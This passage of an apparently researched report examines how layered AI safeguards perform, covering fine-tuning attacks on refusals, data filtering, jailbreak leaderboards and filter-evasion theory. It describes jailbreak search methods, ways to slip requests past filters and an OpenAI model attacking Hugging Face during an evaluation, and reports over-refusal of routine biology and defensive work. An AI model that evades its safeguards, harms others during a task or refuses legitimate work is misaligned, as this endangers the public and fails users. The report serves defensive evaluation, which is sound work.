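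The scores are noisy. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. In some groups, relying on a single judge would have made the patch appear to reduce safety instead of improving it. Han and Takahashi call their effect sizes "directional" evidence, which seems fair.

The patch could help a company repair a model before offering it to customers. It doesn't protect against a malicious user with a private copy, who would leave the patch out. Han and Takahashi also warn that someone could misuse the same method to weaken refusals, so they plan a staged release.

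### When customers fine-tune a closed model

A closed provider that offers fine-tuning lets customers change the training-time layer. It still has four places to intervene, because the new model runs on its computers:

1. It can screen the training examples before it uses them.
2. It can test the finished model and withhold it if refusals have weakened.
3. It can run the same filters on the new model's traffic as on everyone else's.
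4. It can review how the customer uses the model, and delete the model or close the account.

Screening the examples is the weakest of these, since Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful. Testing the finished model doesn't depend on spotting bad examples. Qi and colleagues measured the damage with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and a provider could run a similar set before and after each fine-tuning job. This would catch accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks, but ordinary tests could easily miss a model that a customer has trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

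Real-time filters matter most here. In the first section's idealised example, if a model lost its refusals completely but the filter still ran, the attackers' success rate would rise from one in a hundred to one in ten. On a downloaded copy with neither refusals nor a filter, every attack would succeed.

This assumes that the filter works as well on the fine-tuned model as on the original. A classifier that reads only text should, but a probe that reads the model's activations may not, because fine-tuning changes them. Han and Takahashi measured how similar the direction associated with refusal in each model's activations was to the original model's. In the Llama group, similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means an identical direction. They measured refusal, not the harm that a provider's probe detects, but their result is a good reason to retest a probe after each fine-tuning job.

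| Arrangement | Trained refusals | Filters and monitoring | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | As the provider trained them | The provider's | The provider |
| Closed model fine-tuned by a customer | Possibly weakened | The provider's | The provider |
| Open model on a hosted service | As the host received or changed them | The host's, if any | The host, on its own service only |
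| Downloaded open model | As the owner leaves them | The owner's, if any | Nobody |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer of open models who can't rely on refusals or filters can try to make sure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. Their method resembles the cascades that providers use on live traffic:

1. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 specialist documents related to biological threats.
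2. A simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look.
3. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove.

These steps together took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the third step and removed every document the search had picked out, about 8% of the pretraining data.

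The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but no worse on unrelated subjects. More impressively, the filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. Models protected only by later safety training withstood less than a tenth as much.

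Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, and a group with enough suitable text and a modest budget could train on more. The result shows that the attack becomes considerably more expensive and that the attacker must find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

The models were also small and fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered model got about half the questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. A model with a search tool could also look them up, since the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a serious limit now that models routinely work as agents with internet access.

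Deleting documents by keyword also removes harmless and useful ones, and the effects may not show up in a small model. Arnett and colleagues, who filter historical texts for abusive language, report that in one collection of old newspapers, a word on many blocklists always referred to female dogs or other animals. A keyword filter for biological threats would similarly remove papers that vaccine researchers need.

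The method also works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge specific to biological weapons makes up a small part of a model's training data, but hacking draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn as well as possible. Z.ai went further and trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

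### Tamper resistance and worst-case tests

Developers can also train a finished model to resist changes. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful subjects but not of other subjects. An extension disturbs the model's activations during training in ways designed to bring the harmful behaviour back.

O'Brien and colleagues used both as baselines, and data filtering beat them by more than a factor of ten. They chose not to test a third method, TAR, because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Circuit breaking did complement data filtering, since it gave some protection when dangerous information appeared in the prompt. None of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

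If attackers can probably undo the safety training, a developer should find out what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger version to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

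This is a much more realistic test of an open model than counting how often it refuses, but it has two weaknesses. The developer gets one attempt to predict what outsiders will do to the weights over years, with better fine-tuning methods and tools. Comparing each release with the open models already available can also justify a long series of small increases in risk, because each new model raises the baseline for the next.

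A developer can at least delay the release of a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

### How closely open models follow closed ones

An attacker blocked by a closed provider's filters may be able to get similar help from an open model. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

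*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first reached the best open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The leading US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

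The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's Barry estimates it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on GLM-5.3, the best open model in the October comparison. Earlier in the year, UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

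The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI used to test GPT-5.6. According to Axios, this was better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks, which may have helped more with this benchmark than with hacking in general. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't prepare for them.

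All these measures start from the public release of a closed model. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best open model and the best model anywhere is larger than measured.

### What closed filters achieve in the meantime

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that there is little point in debating who may use Anthropic's Mythos when freely available models have nearly caught up. There is good evidence that those models are useful to attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Axios also mentions researchers' finding that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

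Open models are also cheaper. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. An attacker who can succeed with an open model has no reason to pay more for a closed one and then have to get past its filters.

The filters on closed models are useful while open-weight models lack the newest abilities, because they give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes the gap as a chance for defenders to use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Six months is long enough to find and fix many vulnerabilities, provided that someone does the work and users install the updates.

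People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose that time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an argument from the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence of harm. After "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert admitted to being nervous about the argument but largely stood by it, pointing out that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack.

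A month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, since serious attacks take time to prepare and victims may not notice them at once. October's vulnerability disclosures are also ambiguous, because defenders often find disclosed vulnerabilities before attackers do. Neither shows how many attackers used open models, or how many would have been stopped without them.

A filter's value seems to depend on the task it blocks. Blocking help that any downloadable model can give, as Kimi K2.7 could in the Fable 5 jailbreak, inconveniences honest users and stops very few attackers. A filter is much more useful when it blocks something that only the newest closed models can do. Providers should therefore be able to relax some filters as open models catch up.

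UK AISI warns that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity is a poor guide to the gap in biology. If developers of open models removed the most dangerous material from their training data, open models could stay behind closed ones for longer in biology, and the filters on closed models would remain useful. All developers of open models would have to do this, because users could avoid the filters by turning to a single capable open model trained on unfiltered data.

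### What openness offers

People want open models for the same features that make them hard to control. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records outside the organisation, which also avoids the conflict with closed providers over data retention. Nobody else can change or withdraw a model that a user has downloaded. This matters to users who lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June.

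Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes uses of open models that a commercial provider might never have served. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it has picked favourable cases. The models are also small and specialised, so a rule aimed at the most capable open models could exempt them.

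Outsiders can inspect open weights, and much safety research depends on this. Hu and colleagues, for example, needed to disable parts of a model for their experiments on refusals. O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data so that others could study the effects of the filtering. But weights reveal only part of how a developer made a model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

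Defenders need access too, and the filters on closed models sometimes block them. After one of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate the breach. It says that the leading US models refused, so it used GLM-5.2. Vetted-access programmes are meant for such users, but an organisation in an emergency may not have time to apply.

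## Independent tests of how much protection the layers give

A filter adds protection only when it stops an answer the model would otherwise have given. Outside testers find this hard to measure because they usually see only whether the service as a whole answered.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Harm gets through a two-layer defence with probability

P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complies).

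If the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter misses 5% of the resulting answers, 0.5% of attacks succeed. A provider can easily get the filter's miss rate wrong by measuring it on a large collection of recorded attacks, most of which the model would have refused anyway. The attacks that get past the model are probably better than average. If 60% of those also evade the filter, 6% of all attacks succeed, twelve times as many.

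The two figures for the filter can't both come from the same attacks. If the filter misses 5% of a set of attacks, at most 5% of that set can succeed, even if the model fails on every attack the filter misses. The 6% result is therefore possible only if the attacks are harder for the filter to catch than those the provider used to measure it. This is a realistic worry because attackers keep looking for new methods, and a provider can test only on attacks it knows about.

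In Anthropic's own comparison, the first constitutional classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that training had let through. To measure the same rate, outsiders need a way to observe the model without its filters.

### Tests with the filter off, or newly on

The cleanest method is to send the same requests to the same model with the filters on and off, which requires the provider's help. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way, using requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. An early variant refused 2.1% of the requests with the biological classifiers off, and the service blocked all of them with the full production safeguards on. The filter therefore stopped the roughly 98% of requests that the model would not have refused.

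Not all of those unrefused requests produced fully harmful answers. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, though SecureBio points out that the same help could work on a dangerous sequence. The requests were also undisguised, so the result shows that the filter detects such requests but doesn't show whether it can withstand a jailbreak.

Earlier checkpoints, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with the classifiers off. SecureBio found that the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright without its filters. Even a perfect filter would have added nothing to the result on those models. A filter's measured contribution depends on the model behind it, and a fault in the model's training can make the filter look much more valuable.

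A second method is to watch what happens when a provider changes its filters. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Of these, 249 concern the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe and 149 concern dual-use research. Marshall and colleagues think a model should refuse both kinds for general users and answer the other 144, which are harmless or only sound risky.

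SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74% between two runs of this test. None of the refusals in the first run came from a service-level block, but almost all of those in the second did, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Gemini answered 54% of the prompts in the first run and 26% in the second, so if the model itself had not changed, the filter would have missed about 48% (26/54) of the prompts that Gemini used to answer.

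The hazardous set includes dual-use prompts that Google may have chosen to allow, so this result does not necessarily mean the filter is poor. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also reports that Gemini answered the harmless prompts as often after the improvement as before.

These measurements can go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. SecureBio traced both changes to service-level blocks, and a customer could not have learned of either change from a company's launch document.

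### Counting who refused

Testers who can't switch off a filter can still separate its blocks from the model's own refusals, because a blocked request usually returns an error from the service, while a model that refuses writes a reply. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that reports the two separately.

The index combines five sets of tests. Four are public, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The tests cover harms that nearly everyone condemns and leave out matters of judgement such as political bias. They measure the percentage of harmful requests each model refuses and the percentage of harmless requests of the same type it answers. The index averages the two percentages, giving more weight to refusals.

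Suppose such a score were an ordinary weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused everything would score 67, and one that answered everything would score 33. The weights therefore determine how much a model's score falls when it refuses harmless requests.

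Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is sensible, because a determined user would leave the classifiers out. But it means a closed model's score reflects both safety training and filtering, while an open model's score reflects only training. If a closed model does better, the reason may be better training, better filtering, or both.

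Separating the refusals by layer helps to explain such a difference, but it doesn't measure how much protection the filter adds. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests. The filter blocks 80 before they reach the model, and the model refuses 15 of the other 20 and answers 5. If the model would have refused 76 of the 80 blocked requests anyway, removing the filter would raise the number of harmful answers only from 5 to 9. The filter could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 80 harmful answers, depending on how the model would have responded to the blocked requests.

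Several biology studies have also found that filters act first. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on routine research tasks and tasks that concealed a hazard. The agents refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones, and most refusals came from providers' filters before the agent had begun to reason. Agents with room to reason showed some ability to identify more of the real threats.

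In one version of the test, the agents only had to judge whether a task was acceptable. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that one GPT-5.5 set-up refused 60% of the routine tasks, and that filters caused two-thirds of those refusals. LatchBio suggests this is because the routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while the testers had kept obvious warning signs out of the hazardous ones. This makes the test difficult for filters, but an attacker would leave those signs out too.

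*RefusalBench* compared 19 models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical biology prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, which would turn a refusal rate of 10% into one of 70%. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety code, so *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to how people access the model rather than to its weights. The estimate is rough because the study included few models from each company. Allowing for that, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 78.

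Outsiders can't tell which of a provider's safeguards caused a block. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* explains that input classifiers, output classifiers and probes all look like the same service-level refusal to a tester. Occasionally, there is evidence that the model itself mattered more than the filters. A later version of Grok 4.6 had the best results so far on LatchBio's benchmark, and LatchBio attributed them mainly to the model's intelligence and to a lesser extent to input classifiers.

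### Four closed services, the same attacks

Most of these tests used few or no jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside comparison of models under attack. It tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. All four are closed services, so each provider could run any filters it chose.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They then used these 1,500 attacks to try to get 360 harmful answers, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical ones that would be dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and half were openly malicious.

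Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so a three-stage funnel discarded the weak ones early. The funnel treated each combination of attack, model and area separately:

1. The attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it faced all 72 requests in the area, and counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

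An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time, so this screening should reject few effective attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
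| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

An attack in this table had to be universal in only one area. Even so, 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok met that standard, so someone with experience would hardly have needed to search for one.

For Grok, average spending was $58 per jailbreak that worked in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every area tested, though neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

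Being closed clearly did not make Grok or Gemini robust. Timm and colleagues also put each of the 360 requests to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and Sol with one each, and Fable with none. A test of plain requests alone would therefore have missed the difference between Gemini and Sol, which appeared only under jailbreaks.

### Where the services blocked requests

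Timm and colleagues did not switch off any filters, so their main results don't separate the effects of the two layers. But they recorded how often each service blocked the plain requests before the model started to write. Comparing those rates with the results of the random search gives a clue about the second layer. The rates below are averages over the two kinds of request.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
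|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% blocked; jailbroken | 1%; jailbroken | 1%; held | 100%; held |
| Biological | 82%; held | 99%; held | 90%; held | 100%; held |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%; jailbroken | 0%; jailbroken | 11%; held | 100%; held |
| Explosives | 0%; jailbroken | 0%; jailbroken | 8%; held | 100%; held |
| Cyber | 0%; jailbroken | 0%; jailbroken | 88%; held | 100%; held |

The random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the nine cases where the service blocked more than 80% of plain requests. The eight cases where it found one all had block rates below 40%. For both Grok and Gemini, the search failed in biology, the one area where their services blocked most requests, and succeeded in every other area. Gemini's biology result fits SecureBio's finding that Google had strengthened its service-level blocking of biology requests.

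This is good circumstantial evidence that filters add a lot of protection, but not proof, because companies that filter biology heavily have probably also trained their models hardest on biology. Some of the apparent strength in biology may also come from FAR.AI's automated grader, which missed about a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people checked, more than in any other area. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score only about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The grader probably misses a smaller share on strong attacks, since expert-built attacks did produce ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

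GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception. It resisted the attacks in chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons, although its service blocked few plain requests in those areas. Either its trained refusals withstood the attacks, or filters that run later stopped the answers. OpenAI uses both, and the data can't show which was responsible. Fable's results are even harder to interpret because its service blocked every plain request, so the model's training was hardly tested.

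FAR.AI also tested only harmful requests, so a service that blocked everything would do perfectly on its leaderboard. It tested Fable in July, when Fable's filter was still diverting nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. The leaderboard doesn't measure the effect on people who asked harmless ones.

### What a search that finds nothing can prove

The $14,000 figure for Fable and Sol is based on the rule of three, which says that if all n attacks in a test fail, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of such attacks work. After 1,000 failures, that bound is about 0.3%, so an attacker drawing at random from the same pool would need at least 333 attempts on average to find an attack that works. FAR.AI combines a bound of this kind with the cost of testing each attack to get about $14,200.

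This is a lower bound on the average cost, so some attackers could spend less. If 0.3% of the attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. FAR.AI's table gives the same $14,200 for every model and area where the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure therefore reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular defence, and a larger search that found nothing would have given a higher figure.

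The bound also applies only to the kind of attack in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They sent ordinary chat requests and did not test the models as agents. Their expert chose attacks that generally work well, without tuning them to a particular model.

Other testers have shown how much these exclusions matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older model, but UK AISI had developed one for cybersecurity in six hours. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing. Its staff could adjust their attacks as they went and had better access than the public. A clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that a service withstands ready-made attacks, which is still useful to know because two of the four flagship models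 did not withstand them.

The grader also made errors, missing 23.6% of the successful answers in the checked sample across all areas and counting 2.3% of the failures as successes. At that rate of misses, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than FAR.AI reported, perhaps for Fable and Sol as well. The gap between the models is so large that the misses are unlikely to explain it.

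The test also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, validated the grader. They looked for specific, usable detail, so a detailed but wrong recipe could have counted as a success.

### Hours and attempts

UK AISI measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, roughly forty times as long. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

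The increase is impressive, and it may understate the improvement, because the testers had presumably become more skilled by then. But the comparison covers only two models. The figure also measures the whole service, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from filters. Progress against biological misuse may not carry over to other areas. The jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took about as long as the one for the better-protected model in the 2025 comparison, though it concerned cybersecurity.

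Seven hours is also not much for someone planning a serious attack. The time matters more if the attacker has to spend it on a service that monitors its users and can close the account.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead estimates the chance that a single attempt gets through. Its figures cover newer models than FAR.AI's:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
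| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even at these low rates, attackers can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them would have a 44% chance of at least one biological success against Astra and a 72% chance against Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, and the tracker's headline rates don't separate trained refusals from filters. Still, providers should also look for repeated attempts by the same account, because a persistent person will soon get past a defence that blocks 97% of attempts.

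Attackers who adapt to a system's responses have defeated layered defences at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding a second layer makes a successful attack harder but not impossible.

### What a weaker filter cannot catch

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some failures. Providers want filters that use much less computation than the models they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

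The proof relies on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Dividing the work among many computers doesn't make it faster. If the model has enough computing time to open the puzzle but the filter has only a tenth of that, the filter can't distinguish a puzzle containing a harmful request from one containing a harmless request. It must therefore let both through or block both. The proof also covers harmful prompts that look like ordinary text, so blocking everything that resembles a puzzle doesn't solve the problem.

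The result depends on several assumptions:

- The puzzles are secure. Cryptographers commonly make assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.
- The filter has substantially less computing time than the model.
- The filter has only the prompt to go on.
- The model is able to open the puzzle and willing to act on what it finds.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for commercial models. The theorem shows that vulnerable models can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. A model might refuse a request after working out what it was, as OpenAI's reasoning models are trained to do.

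The third assumption suggests a way around the problem. Once the protected model has uncovered a hidden request, a probe may be able to use that work to detect the request with little extra computation. A filter that reads the answer has a similar advantage, unless the answer is also disguised. Ball and colleagues show that in some settings, filtering answers can be intractable too.

The theorem is a reason not to rely on a small filter alone, however well the provider trains it, but it does not show how often real filters fail. People have bypassed deployed filters with much simpler disguises than cryptographic puzzles, so today's filters probably fall well short of the theoretical limit.

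### Are jailbroken answers worse?

An attacker who gets past both layers may still receive a poor answer, because disguising a request makes the model's task harder and may make its scientific answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a science test, but it scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. If such losses were reliable, they would act as a third layer of protection without extra work by the developer.

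*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named the loss in performance that jailbreaks can cause. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers they could mark. Some attacks reduced the models' performance by as much as 91%, while at least one had no effect. The size of the loss was not consistently related to how often an attack succeeded, and it did not shrink as models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

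*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic itself, reached a different conclusion about stronger models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length.

The two studies may not conflict. In the 2026 tests, the weaker models often couldn't decode a disguised question, so they never got to the science. Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku could not. The Llama models differed greatly in size, but perhaps not enough in their ability to decode disguises. The newer study also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

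Filters can still increase the loss of model ability by forcing attackers to use elaborate disguises. Most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifier. Some of the more complicated ones evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. However, the automated attack that got nearly every request past the classifier reduced performance by less than 5% on all three protected models.

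A 7.7% loss of ability offers very little protection. If 6% of attacks get past both layers, treating the loss as a third factor lowers the figure only to about 5.5%, while halving the filter's misses would lower it to 3%. Anthropic's researchers recommend that companies stop counting on a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release. The recommendation is more convincing because it goes against the interest of Anthropic, which had earlier cited such losses as reassuring.

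The 2026 study tested only Claude models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, which leaves some gaps in the evidence. Losses were also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory.

Longer tasks might be affected even more, because small errors may build up over many steps. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals lost an average of 40% on an agentic task. But in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 on hacking tasks, the best universal jailbreak reduced the model's success rate by less than one percentage point.
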